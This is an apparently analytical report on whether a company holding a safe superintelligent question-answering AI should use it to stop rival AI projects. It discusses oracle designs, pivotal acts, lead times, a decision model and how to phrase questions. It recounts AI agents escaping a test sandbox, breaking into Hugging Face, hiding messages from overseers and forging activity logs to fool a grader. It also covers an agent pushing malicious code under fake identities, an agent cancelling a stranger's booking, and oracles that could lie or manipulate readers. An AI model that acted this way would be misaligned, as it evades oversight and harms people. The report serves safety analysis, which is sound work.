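# Using a superintelligent question-answering AI to stop rival AI projects

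## The strategy and where it comes from

Some AI safety researchers expect that the first organisation to build a safe AI far more capable than any human will have competitors close behind it, some of them careless. One proposed response is for the leading organisation to use its AI to stop the others. In the version that looks most cautious, the AI only answers questions. Its owners ask it how to prevent every competing project from building something dangerous and how to keep the world stable afterwards, and people carry out the answer.

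Suppose a company has a superintelligent question-answering AI. It answers questions in physics, biology, economics and military planning better than the best human specialists, and the company's engineers have good grounds for trusting it. Two other companies and a foreign government laboratory are about a year behind and do little safety work. The company has asked them to slow down, and they have declined. The company's directors must decide whether to ask the AI how to stop the rival projects.

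In this report, the holder is the company, state or group that controls the first superintelligent question-answering AI. A rival is any other project that could build AI of comparable or greater power, and the lead is the time between the holder's success and the first rival's. The holder wants a halt, meaning that rivals cannot or do not build such AI. A halt could result from wrecked data centres or from a treaty that everybody keeps.

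### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

An oracle is an AI that affects the world only through its answers to questions. The definition comes from *Thinking inside the box* (2012), by the Oxford researchers Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. They studied oracles because making a superintelligent AI safe in general had turned out harder than expected. Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* compares the oracle with two other designs, the genie and the sovereign, which Katja Grace summarised for a reading group in *Superintelligence 15* (2014). A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one, while a sovereign acts on its own in the world to pursue objectives that may be very long-range.

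An oracle is attractive because people decide whether to act on its answers. They can read a plan and reject it. Bostrom similarly suggests, in comparing oracles with genies, that anyone who intends to confine a genie tightly might do better to deny it access to the world and ask it for blueprints.

It is less clear how much protection this gives. Grace reports Bostrom's view that each of the three designs could more or less emulate the others, so they differ in how people try to control them but hardly at all in what they could ultimately achieve. Bostrom also thinks that whoever can make a good oracle can probably make a generally capable AI. For the strategy, this means that a holder could ask its oracle how to build a genie, and that a rival who rediscovers the holder's methods has no particular reason to stop at an oracle.

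Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, raised an older objection. In a passage that Grace quotes, he wrote that people suggest oracles because answering a question doesn't feel to a human like pursuing a goal. But a machine that produces superhuman answers has to decide what to learn, how to process it and which of the countless possible replies to give, which is all goal-directed work. Saying that an AI only answers questions describes how it acts, but not what it is optimising for. Bostrom allows that an oracle could be either a mere tool or a full agent confined to giving answers.

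### The argument

The case for the strategy has four premises.

1. Rivals will soon build dangerous AI. When the lead runs out, at least one of them will have a system that could cause a catastrophe from which humanity does not recover.
2. The oracle is safe. Its answers are honest, and asking it questions does no harm that the holder did not intend.
3. The oracle's advice can bring about a halt, using only the people, money and equipment that the holder can muster before the lead runs out.
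4. No gentler course works in time. Publishing safety research, lobbying for regulation or appealing to the rivals' good sense would leave at least one of them going ahead.

Therefore the holder should ask the oracle how to bring about a halt, and should act on the answer.

The strategy works only if advice alone, with humans carrying it out, could give the holder enough power to stop everyone else. Anyone who disagrees can reject the argument at its third premise, because the holder would then have nothing useful to ask for. The rest of the discussion assumes that advice could be enough.

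Even so, the conclusion does not follow from the four premises. Someone could accept all four and still deny that a company's board may decide for eight billion people who never chose it. The argument needs a premise about legitimacy, meaning the right to make a decision that binds others, as distinct from being correct about it. It also needs the claim that the world after the halt, with the oracle's holder in a commanding position, is better than living with the risk the halt removed. Bostrom grants that people may misuse an oracle that works as intended, so the oracle's safety does not establish that claim.

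A holder would meet these premises roughly in the order of its decisions. It first has to estimate how close and how dangerous its rivals are, which tests whether they will soon build what it fears and whether there is time for anything slower. When it questions the oracle and judges the reply, it tests whether the oracle is safe in the sense the argument needs. If it tries persuasion or a treaty, it learns whether gentler methods really fail. If they do, only sabotage and force remain, and their chances of success determine whether good advice can bring about a halt at all. The question of legitimacy is whether the holder has any right to choose among these means. Whether the world is better for the halt depends partly on the power the holder keeps once the rivals are gone and partly on how long the halt lasts, since a halt that lapses after three years with no plan for what follows only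 postpones the catastrophe.

### Two origins

The strategy takes its instrument from one body of writing and its purpose from another.

The strategy uses an oracle, a superintelligent AI that only answers questions, as discussed by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom. They worry that a superintelligent machine would have great power to direct the future according to possibly flawed goals, and they analyse and criticise various methods of controlling an oracle. They conclude that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but "still remains potentially dangerous".

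The strategy's purpose comes from MIRI, which came to think that humanity would most likely survive if one leading project used its AI to end the danger. In a fundraising post, MIRI (2017) reasoned backwards from a good long-run future to what would have to happen first. The resulting sequence starts with one project that has a technological edge in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all kinds of intellectual work. That project builds a "minimal aligned AGI", a system that does what its builders intend and has only the capabilities the job requires. The system automates a small set of science and engineering tasks, and the resulting technology ends what MIRI calls the acute risk period, the years in which somebody's AGI might destroy everything. In the stable period that follows, humanity can work out without hurry what kind of future it wants. MIRI thought this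 was essential because people who rushed to lock in their own idea of the best future would probably make catastrophic mistakes.

Retellings of this chain can easily omit two features. First, the system in the middle is closer to a genie than to an oracle, because it carries out tasks. Second, MIRI set demanding conditions for the project running it, including trustworthy command, a commitment to the common good, strong operational security and a lead long enough to spend substantial time on safety. MIRI did not believe that any existing project met them all. The four-premise argument contains no such conditions, so it implies that any holder of a safe oracle should go ahead.

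Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) bases its case mainly on time pressure and leaves its conditions mostly unstated. Chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, he argues, so two years after the leading actor is able to destroy the world, five other actors will be able to as well. If all the powerful actors held back, they would only delay the deadline, unless hardware and software progress stopped worldwide. Building a weak and harmless system doesn't help either, because somebody else builds the strong one six months later. He concludes that while only one or a few actors have AGI, they must use it for a "pivotal act" that prevents anyone else from building an unaligned AGI. His usual example is to burn all GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He says he doesn't advocate this, but offers it as a mild overestimate of how powerful the real act would have to be. He adds that every pivotal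 act he knows of lies outside what people will currently discuss in public.

Whether such an act seems justified depends mostly on what one expects to happen without it. Yudkowsky thinks everyone will die on the present course, and he writes that he would accept a powerful AGI that did the necessary engineering with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. Compared with everyone dying, almost any concentration of power seems acceptable. Someone who puts the risk from rivals at five per cent has much more reason to fear the power that the act would give whoever controls the AI.

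MIRI's chain did not call for an oracle, and Yudkowsky's arguments count against using one for this purpose. In *AGI Ruin* he denies that there is any "pivotal weak act", meaning an act that would stop all rivals but that an AI too weak to be dangerous could carry out. He also denies that humans could check a world-saving output from an AGI before using it, because its value would depend on facts about the world that they did not know. And he thinks a much smarter system could probably escape human control just by showing people its outputs. Assuming that the oracle is safe, as the strategy does, answers some of these objections. Checking its plans would still be difficult, because people may be unable to work out the consequences of even an honest plan.

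According to MIRI's account of its history, its leadership became pessimistic in 2020 about whether its existing research, or the field's, would produce results in time, and from 2023 it put much of its effort into warning a broad audience.

### What counts as a pivotal act

In the sense relevant to someone who holds such an AI, a pivotal act is a single action, usually done with advanced AI, that decisively improves humanity's chance of surviving AI development. The original definition comes from *Pivotal act*, an article on Arbital, a now-archived website for explaining technical ideas. It applies the term to actions that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later".

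"Pivotal" originally described both good and bad events, so an AI wiping out humanity would have counted as a pivotal event. Researchers found that this left them without a precise word for the winning moves. According to Arbital, by late 2021 they used "pivotal act" only for good events that settle a win or drastically raise the odds of one, and called the bad events "existential catastrophes". The phrase took some years to catch on. Raemon (2022), in *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, dates the Arbital article to 2015 but first heard people discuss the term in 2020, and saw it spread after MIRI released a series of conversations in 2021. He suspects that most people picked it up from context and never read the definition.

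Arbital calls the term "pivotal" "guarded", meaning that people will be tempted to stretch it and should not. The worry is that researchers who learn their project matters less than they had thought will argue that it is still "relevant" through some long chain of influences. Neither curing cancer nor making a billion dollars on the stock market counts as pivotal. The list of candidates includes preventing the origin of all hostile superintelligences, with the hope that in the good case this would be temporary and the collateral damage acceptable. A unified world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies is only a borderline case, though many people would regard that as about the largest political change imaginable.

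One of the article's examples is an oracle that, for safety, can output only machine-checkable proofs of theorems its operators chose in advance. The operators discard each proof after checking it, so they learn only that the theorem is provable. This might advance mathematics, but Arbital does not count it as pivotal, because nobody has found a way to save the world by learning that a particular theorem has a proof, and rivals would carry on as before. The strategy needs an oracle that can take an open-ended question about human affairs and return a plan, so its holder would have to give up the narrowness that makes the theorem-prover easy to trust.

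A halt may not be pivotal by itself. Raemon objects to using "pivotal" for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. A commenter on his post replied that delay can qualify if it comes with a second plan for turning the extra years into lasting safety, or if it can continue for as long as the work takes. This seems right, and it means the holder has to know what the halt is for as well as stop its rivals.

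Another commenter wanted to drop the term because it "nudges people to come up with heroic actions", which are mostly not how people make complex systems safe. Engineers protect a nuclear power station with layers of defence and small interventions at many points, so that no single failure spreads. A commando team could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and shutting down the reactor, but nobody designs a safety programme around commando raids. Andrew Critch, another researcher, has argued that the idea also damages the institutions that adopt it. A defender of the term replied in the same thread that rules of thumb about safety engineering don't show whether AGI is an exception, and that no smooth process leads to a good outcome unless somebody deliberately does something large.

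The power-station comparison is weaker than it looks, because an operator controls the whole plant and a holder does not control its rivals. The complaint still weakens the premise that no gentler course works in time. A holder looking for one decisive act will tend to judge each modest measure by whether it would be enough alone, and nearly all of them will fail that test. Thirty of them together might still be enough, and the holder could ask the oracle about that too.

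## Whether the strategy is needed and there is time for it

Before asking the oracle how to stop rivals, its holder should know that the oracle is safe, that there is enough time to act on the answer before rivals catch up, and that the rivals are dangerous enough to justify the attempt. No superintelligent oracle exists, so nobody can check these conditions directly, but existing systems and forecasts give some idea of how hard they would be to meet.

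### The systems of 2026

The leading AI systems of 2026 are agents. People give them a goal, and the agents choose the steps and carry them out with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Several have broken into real computer systems without permission.

The largest case came to light in July 2026. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must exploit a software vulnerability to retrieve a secret code called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately in an isolated environment, but they found a previously unknown flaw in the service that supplied the environment with software packages, gained wider permissions and reached the public internet. They then used more vulnerabilities and stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This account comes from Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, who draw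 on investigations by OpenAI and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

About 1,200 agents had been passing messages and files to each other, over 70,000 in all, and some 700 of these agents joined the attack. They had been leaving notes for one another in the package service since May. When OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July and erased the notes, the agents started again by writing messages in folder names. An OpenAI team had noticed some of this in late May, but the company didn't begin a wider investigation until 19 July.

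The agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the automated grader worked so that their results would look legitimate, rather than to steal answers. They already had a shortcut for calculating correct flags, but they expected the grader to inspect their activity records and reject flags obtained that way. The grader actually checked only whether a flag was correct. The agents also developed ways to make an activity record show one command when they had run another, and about 7% of the agents that investigators examined had tried this on a small scale.

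This motive is more worrying for a prospective holder than the break-in. A board that asks how to stop its rivals will judge whether the answer looks sound, and these agents went to great lengths to look sound to a grader. Taking away their tools would turn them into oracles, but it would not remove the skill at looking sound that they learned in training.

Text alone can also do harm. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which Lu and Bengio also describe, an agent submitted malicious code to a real public software project. It invented online identities to make it look as if other people independently supported the change, and it kept pressing the human maintainer to accept the code after someone had identified it as harmful. An oracle could attempt the same kind of persuasion in its answers.

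These tests were unusual, so they are poor evidence of how often agents behave this way in ordinary use. Lu and Bengio add a more everyday case. An Australian user asked his personal agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. He had only asked a question, but the agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and it removed the first person on the waiting list. It could not undo the cancellation afterwards.

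There is some evidence on the other side. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. In one incident, an older model continued after recognising that its target was probably real. In another, a newer model stopped. This is encouraging, but two incidents can't establish a trend.

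### Scientist AI

Scientist AI is one serious attempt to build something closer to a safe oracle. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, is developing it at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in Montreal in 2025. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) first described the system as having two parts: a world model that generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. Both track their own uncertainty. The paper proposes using the system to help scientists, check the actions that AI agents propose, and help researchers build superintelligence more safely. To prevent self-fulfilling forecasts, the paper suggests having the system predict what would happen in an imagined world where the system does not exist or has no influence.

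The latest theoretical result, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, summer 2026), traces the danger in current systems to two features of their training. First, models learn to imitate human writing, which may mean imitating human drives such as self-preservation. Second, developers then reward them for answers that evaluators like, which favours answers chosen for their effect on people.

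The new design centres on a Predictor, which estimates the probability that a statement is true. It avoids imitation by separating claims from facts before training. If a company has stated that its product is safe, the training data record only that the company said so, and the Predictor has to estimate how likely the claim is to be true. The design also satisfies a condition called consequence invariance, which means that developers never reward or select a Predictor for the effects of its answers. The Predictor can forecast the effects of giving an answer, but nothing in its training favours one effect over another.

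A dangerous Predictor might still emerge by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove an upper limit on the chance of this:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

To define R and C, they sort all possible Predictors into bands by how far their answers depart from the honest ones. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share.

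They expect R to be tiny because the harms they have in mind require many coordinated errors. In one illustration, a Predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's messages, and serious harm requires it to pass 100 dangerous messages for each of 100 users. If one Predictor in a hundred would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of Predictors making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They stress that the figures are only illustrative and that their theorem does not assume independence.

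The result depends almost entirely on C and R, which nobody can compute directly in practice. Researchers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but finding none would not prove it. Errors could also be correlated, since a single flaw that made a Predictor underrate one kind of danger could produce thousands of matching mistakes. The illustration may therefore make safety look much easier than it is.

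Even a perfect guarantee would leave out much of what the holder needs. It covers goals that arise inside the Predictor, but not deliberate misuse by people. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a plain-language account of the result, also excludes one-off honest mistakes and larger agentic systems that people build around the Predictor. The holder probably needs such a system, because a Predictor only estimates probabilities and something else has to propose the plans. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a commentary on the research programme, describes keeping a Predictor free of such additions as "a governance commitment".

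Predicting may also be closer to planning than the design implies. A commenter on *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks*, a post about the proposal on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that an AI that only grades chess moves becomes a chess player once somebody labels its outputs as moves. Similarly, a Predictor that can grade plans for a halt is close to being a planner.

The design also includes a guardrail that might block the strategy. The guardrail withholds an answer if giving it would raise the odds of a specified harm too much, compared with giving no answer. One example of such a harm that Bengio and colleagues give is the concentration of economic, computational or political resources in a single actor. A plan to stop every rival might well cause this, so the guardrail might withhold the answer the holder needs. The holder could remove this harm from the specification,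 but would then have no safeguard against one of the main dangers of its own plan. Bengio and colleagues also assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, and they say that cases where silence is risky need separate analysis. One such case is a holder who expects a rival to cause a catastrophe within the year.

This is still mostly theory. Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for the process that separates claims from facts, but they do not give a finished algorithm and leave experimental tests to future work. In November 2026, LawZero's research page listed papers on the concept and a study of existing language models, but no results from a trained Scientist AI. LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany had committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars to the project. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its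 first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail for other companies' models.

That may be too slow. Bengio told CBS News (*"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*) that the Hugging Face incident had led him to expect serious trouble earlier, and that LawZero had turned to shorter-term goals as a result. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast, reports that critics worry Scientist AI may arrive "too late to matter", because frontier AI is advancing so fast and is so expensive to match. This is a serious problem for the strategy, which requires an oracle that is both safe and ahead of everyone else's AI.

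### How long the lead might last

Suppose somebody does build a safe superintelligent oracle first. In 2021 Yudkowsky estimated that there would be a period of three months to two years in which only a very few actors had AGI they could scale up to dangerous levels. He gave this estimate in conversation, as a best case in which many other social difficulties had already been resolved. The first actor's lead over the second could be much shorter, because the estimate covers the whole time that only a few actors have such AI.

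Estimates of current gaps fall within the same range. MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If China paused too, they think the next actor would probably need a couple of years. These are gaps between countries, and a company's closest rival may be in its own country, so its lead could be shorter.

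The number of possible rivals also grows over time. Scher and colleagues note that developers trained several near-frontier models, including DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, with only about 4 or 5 × 10^24 arithmetic operations. Both are open models, which anyone can download. Each year, better algorithms and data let developers get more capability from the same amount of computation, so projects that can't build a dangerous system today may be able to build one later.

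A lead on today's benchmarks may not become an equal lead in superintelligence. Benchmarks measure performance only on tasks people have already set, and they can't distinguish between two systems that both score near the maximum. Scher and colleagues also say it is unclear how long it would take to get from the current frontier to superintelligence, and a company that is six months ahead on coding tests could easily pursue the wrong research direction in that time.

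AI that does AI research might widen the gap in ability. Scher and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which automated research produces substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. But if a rival six months behind follows the same path, it starts its own loop six months later. By then the holder's oracle could be far better than anything the rival has, but the holder would still have had only those six months to carry out its advice, unless it used its advantage to slow the rival down.

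The oracle's holder could have less time than its lead suggests. In the CBS News interview, Bengio warned that models can leak and that others can copy their methods. A rival that stole the oracle would catch up immediately. A careless rival might also cause a catastrophe with a cruder agent, in which case the holder would have to stop it before it caught up.

Testing the oracle also uses up part of the lead. If a company with a six-month lead spends four months making sure its oracle is honest, it has two months left to ask questions, check the answers and act on them. If it skips the tests, it will be acting on the advice of a system it has no good reason to trust. A short lead also favours quick, forcible methods over slow ones that need other people's consent, which makes it more important to know how dangerous the rivals are.

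### How dangerous the rivals must be

A simple model shows how large the danger must be to justify trying to stop rival projects. Let p be the chance that rivals cause a catastrophe if nobody stops them. If the AI's holder does nothing, the chance of a good outcome is 1 − p.

If the holder attempts a halt, let h be the chance that it succeeds. Let a be the chance that success ends in lasting abuse of the holder's power. A failed attempt causes a catastrophe of its own with probability w, perhaps by starting a war, and otherwise leaves the rivals as dangerous as before. The chance of a good outcome is then:

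h(1 − a) + (1 − h)(1 − p)(1 − w)

Suppose h = 0.5, a = 0.15 and w = 0.1. These numbers are invented to show how the model works, and nobody has good estimates of them. If p = 0.2, the attempt gives a 0.785 chance of a good outcome and doing nothing gives 0.80, so the holder should leave its rivals alone. If p = 0.4, the attempt is better, with a 0.695 chance compared with 0.60 for doing nothing. The two options are equal when p is about 0.23.

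In general, the break-even value of p is:

(ha + (1 − h)w) / (h + (1 − h)w)

If a failed attempt does no harm, so that w = 0, this reduces to a. The holder should then act whenever the danger from its rivals is greater than the danger of abuse if it wins, however unlikely it is to win. In practice, failed attempts to stop rival projects are unlikely to be harmless, so h and w matter.

The table shows the break-even point when one input changes and the other two stay as they were.

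| Input changed | Break-even value of p |
|---|---|
| None | 0.23 |
| a = 0.05 | 0.14 |
| a = 0.30 | 0.36 |
| w = 0 | 0.15 |
| w = 0.30 | 0.35 |
| h = 0.20 | 0.39 |
| h = 0.80 | 0.17 |

For small changes near the break-even point, p affects the result most. Raising p by one percentage point improves the attempt relative to inaction by 0.55 points, while the same rise in a worsens it by 0.5 points and in w by 0.39. Raising h by one point improves it by only 0.15, because a failed attempt usually leaves the holder roughly where it would have been anyway. So a holder with limited time should worry more about whether its rivals are dangerous, and about what it would do with victory, than about small improvements to its chance of success.

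People disagree most about p. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%. They also cite a 2023 estimate by Bengio of 20% for a catastrophic outcome, and a range of 10–25% from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. With the invented inputs, making the attempt is worse than not making it at p = 0.1 (0.83 against 0.90) and slightly better at p = 0.25 (about 0.76 against 0.75), so the answer changes within Amodei's range. For someone close to Yudkowsky's view, with p at 0.95, the attempt is better by such a wide margin (about 0.45 against 0.05) that the exact values of the other inputs hardly matter.

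These estimates cover AI development as a whole, including the chance that the leading developer causes the catastrophe, while p applies to a world where one organisation already has a safe superintelligence and its rivals are still racing. The estimates could be too high for that world, because the organisation might share its safety methods, or too low, because some experts may have allowed for the possibility that nobody builds such powerful AI. A 2023 survey question is a little closer to p because it assumes that AI outperforms humans at every task. In response, 38% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The incidents of 2026 are evidence for a higher p, because developers lost control of systems they were watching. But those incidents didn't cause a catastrophe, and they don't establish that a future failure would.

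The model also treats lasting abuse as equally bad as catastrophe. Halving *a* to count abuse as half as bad lowers the break-even point to about 0.16, and doubling *a* to count permanent tyranny as twice as bad as extinction raises it to 0.36.

Changing one input at a time can mislead, because the same facts often affect several of them. For example, many well-hidden rivals would make a catastrophe more likely and a halt harder to achieve. With p = 0.4 and h = 0.2, the attempt is barely better than doing nothing (0.602 versus 0.60). A more forceful attempt might be more likely to succeed but leave the holder with more power to abuse. If h rises to 0.8 while a doubles to 0.3, the break-even point rises to 0.32, so rivals would have to be more dangerous to justify the stronger plan.

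The formula assumes that the oracle is safe. Suppose instead that its advice might lead to a catastrophe, which the holder could avoid by not asking. At p = 0.4, the attempt would then be worthwhile only if the holder were at least 86% confident that the oracle is safe. Nobody could justify that much confidence in a superintelligent system with the evidence available in 2026.

The holder also has better alternatives to a halt than doing nothing. If sharing safety methods and reaching a partial agreement cut p from 0.4 to 0.2, the chance of a good outcome without a halt would be 0.80, compared with 0.695 from attempting one immediately. A holder that overlooks such measures or overestimates the danger from its rivals could attempt a halt that makes the world less safe. This mistake becomes more likely when several actors could each act alone.

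## Asking the question and checking the answer

*Thinking inside the box*, by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, offers some rules for choosing what to ask an oracle. It distinguishes prediction questions ("what would happen if") from problem questions ("how can we achieve this"). For example, a government could ask what would happen to the price of bread if it banned wheat exports, or how to make bread cheaper. The problem question is riskier because it leaves the oracle to choose the means, and the oracle may choose something the government would have forbidden if anyone had thought of it.

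Armstrong and colleagues also prefer narrow questions, with answers that people can check and effects they can undo. They suggest that operators publish their questions in advance and ask only those that pass a nine-tenths vote. The operators should also commit not to ask for power over other people.

"How do we stop our rivals?" breaks nearly all of these rules. It is a very broad problem question, since an answer could draw on law, diplomacy, finance, hacking or war. Nobody can confirm beforehand that the plan will work, and some ways of carrying it out, such as destroying a data centre, are hard to undo. If the holder publishes the question, its rivals learn that they are targets. A nine-tenths vote might pass inside the company, but probably not among a wider public that includes the rivals. The holder is also asking for power over everyone else, since it wants the means to stop them.

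Armstrong and colleagues exempt a wholly secret project from the commitment not to seek power, presumably because a promise can't reassure people who don't know the project exists. A holder that hopes to surprise its rivals would keep its oracle secret and so qualify for the exemption. But a secret project also can't publish its questions or let outsiders vote on them, so outsiders would lose all three protections.

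If the holder argues that these rules suit normal times and that it faces an emergency, it has a reasonable excuse for not publishing the question, but not for dropping the other rules. Publication and voting protect the world from the holder. The holder still needs narrow, checkable questions to protect itself from its oracle's mistakes, because secrecy doesn't make those mistakes less likely.

### Three ways to ask

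The holder can follow more of the rules by rewording its question. It could ask the oracle for an open-ended plan, for a forecast of what each of several policies would do, or for a choice from a list of ten options.

Asking for an open-ended plan could produce ideas that nobody at the company would have had, which is the main reason to consult a superintelligence. It also gives the oracle the most freedom, because the oracle decides which methods to consider, which side effects to mention and how to present the result. A fifty-page plan could easily contain a harmful step that looks harmless.

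To get forecasts, the holder first writes a list of policies itself, such as sharing its safety methods, offering rivals a share of its profits, lobbying for a legal limit on training computation, and doing nothing. For each policy, it asks the AI how likely it is that a rival will build a dangerous system within three years if the holder adopts that policy. The answers are only numbers, and people have already read and understood every policy.

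The holder can test only the forecast for the policy it adopts. Suppose a treaty has a 60% chance of success and a cyberattack has a 45% chance. An oracle that wanted the cyberattack could report 25% for the treaty and an accurate 45% for the attack. The holder would choose the attack, the attack would succeed about as often as forecast, and nobody would discover the lie about the treaty. The holder could expose such lies by sometimes choosing a policy at random, but launching a cyberattack on that basis would be reckless.

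Unintentional errors also mislead the holder if they ask about many policies and pick the one with the best forecast. Suppose a thousand policies are equally good, and the oracle's forecasts have random errors with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. The highest forecast will be about 32 points too high on average, compared with about 15 points for ten policies. A long enough series of prediction questions also amounts to a problem question, because the holder is using the forecasts to search for a plan.

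A choice from a list of ten gives the oracle the least freedom. Its answer carries about 3.3 bits (log₂ 10), which is too little to hold a hidden argument or malicious code. If people have checked that all ten options are tolerable, the worst the oracle can do is pick the worst of them. But this protection depends entirely on the list, since even a one-bit answer is enough to start a war if one of the two options is an attack. Repeated questions also weaken the protection, because twenty in a row let the oracle select one of 10²⁰ sequences of answers, and nobody will have examined them all.

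| Question | What the holder gains | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Open plan | New ideas and a full set of instructions | Harmful steps that nobody recognises |
| Forecast for each policy | A comparison of plans that people understand | False forecasts for policies that nobody tries |
| Choice from ten options | A recommendation of about 3.3 bits | A bad option on the list, or many choices that add up |

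With the safer questions, people have to do more of the inventing themselves. If the only way to achieve a halt is one no human would think of, neither the forecasts nor the list will reveal it.

### Low-bandwidth and counterfactual oracles

Armstrong later proposed two designs that use restrictions like these to remove an oracle's reasons for manipulating its readers. A low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a short list of answers that people have written. Its task ends when it receives a score for how well its answer turns out, so it has nothing to gain from influencing what happens later.

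A counterfactual oracle answers as if nobody will read what it writes. Suppose a random device hides one answer in every hundred from all human readers. When it hides an answer, an automatic system waits to see what happens and scores the answer for accuracy. When people do read the answer, the oracle gets a score of zero, whatever it wrote. Its expected score is therefore:

0.01 × (expected accuracy score if nobody reads the answer) + 0.99 × 0

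The oracle can raise this number only by being accurate when nobody reads the answer. It gains nothing by frightening or flattering its readers, because its score is zero whenever someone reads the answer. People still get a useful forecast 99 times out of 100, since the oracle has to write its answer before the device determines whether anyone will read it.

This works well for a question such as tomorrow's price of copper, because the price will become known whether or not anyone reads the forecast. But if nobody reads a plan for a halt, nobody carries it out, and the automatic system has no result to score. With a low-bandwidth oracle, people would have to adopt its choice and perhaps wait years to learn whether the rivals had stopped before anyone could score it. By then the world would have changed permanently, and in the meantime the oracle would have a reason to influence events in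 its favour. A panel of experts could score the choice immediately, but then the oracle would be learning to please the panel.

A counterfactual oracle could still help with part of the problem by forecasting what rivals will do if nobody reads its answer. That forecast would roughly give the chance of catastrophe without a halt, which was the most important number in the simple model of the holder's decision. But scoring the forecast might take longer than the holder's lead lasts, and after a catastrophe there might be nobody alive to score it.

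The holder could also ask the oracle to predict the report that fifty specialists would write after studying for six months how to stop the rivals. The specialists would do this work only if the random device hid the oracle's answer. The other 99 times in a hundred, the holder would get the predicted report at once. But the report would be only as good as the work of fifty human specialists, which Yudkowsky would say isn't good enough.

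### Whether people can check a sufficiently powerful plan

Yudkowsky, who denies that there are any weak pivotal acts, also thinks that people can't check a plan powerful enough to stop all rivals. His argument in *AGI Ruin* goes roughly like this:

1. People can't stop every rival project today, because the rivals don't want to stop and are about as capable as the people who would like to stop them.
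2. A plan that succeeds must therefore use something that people don't know, if only the fact that a certain series of actions leads to a halt.
3. People who lack this knowledge can't work out everything that the actions will do.
4. So people can't establish that the plan is safe before they carry it out.

He compares this to showing someone in the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner. Even if the design were correct, they wouldn't understand why cold air comes out, because the machine depends on physical regularities they haven't discovered.

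The third step is the weakest, because it is often much easier to check an answer than to find it. Yudkowsky's own *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) gives a good example, the search for short solutions to the Rubik's Cube. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that could solve any position in 20 moves or fewer. Yet a child can check one of these solutions by turning the cube.

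The second step is also doubtful. People may be failing to stop rivals because they are too slow or disorganised, in which case the knowledge they lack could be ordinary. An oracle might work out which minister to approach first and which concession each government cares about most. Whoever holds the oracle could check much of this by asking those governments.

Yudkowsky's argument is much stronger when the plan depends on unfamiliar technology. If the oracle supplies a DNA sequence and claims that the resulting protein is harmless, people may be able to confirm this only by making the protein. They don't need to foresee every consequence of a plan, but they need to rule out disasters, which is hard when the science is new. So how far people can check the oracle's answer depends on whether familiar methods could stop rival projects. Yudkowsky thinks they can't, but his main evidence is that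 nobody has found a way.

Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell had suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which shows people a route and leaves them to decide whether to take it. Yudkowsky answers in the *Reply* that even if people ask the oracle to explain itself, a good explanation may not exist in a form they can use. If someone asks the chess computer Deep Blue why it recommends a pawn move, the true answer is a search through billions of possible continuations.

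Requiring explanations that people understand can cause further problems. In an example Yudkowsky adapts from a reader, a patient asks an oracle for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and it replies that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient believes this and commits suicide, which makes the prediction true and gets rid of the disease at no cost. An oracle that selects answers for how accurately people understand its predictions might give this answer. If the oracle instead selects answers for good results, it may tell people falsehoods that lead them to do what it considers best.

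These examples apply to oracles that choose answers for their effects on people. Bengio's Scientist AI is one attempt to build a system that doesn't. Yudkowsky also says that no particular failure is certain. He mainly objects that nobody has turned the English phrase "just make suggestions" into a safe design. His objection is still fair for the open-plan question, because a plan is useful only for its effects, so something has to select the plan for those effects.

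### The oracle that only proves theorems

The oracle mentioned earlier that outputs only machine-checked proofs is the extreme case of Yudkowsky's argument. However clever the oracle is, a simple program can check each proof completely, and discarding the proof afterwards removes any message hidden in it. The operators learn only whether the proof is valid, which is one bit of information and less than a choice from ten options.

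Yudkowsky takes this kind of system seriously. In a 2021 written conversation with Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, he said that if proving theorems could save the world, he would immediately want research to move in that direction. He imagined aliens who would hand over a safe superintelligence in exchange for a proof of one famous conjecture. In that case, he thought, it might be possible to train a rather shallow AI to find the proof using a huge memory and a very wide search, without learning to reason about the world in general. The problem he sees is that no such exchange is available in reality.

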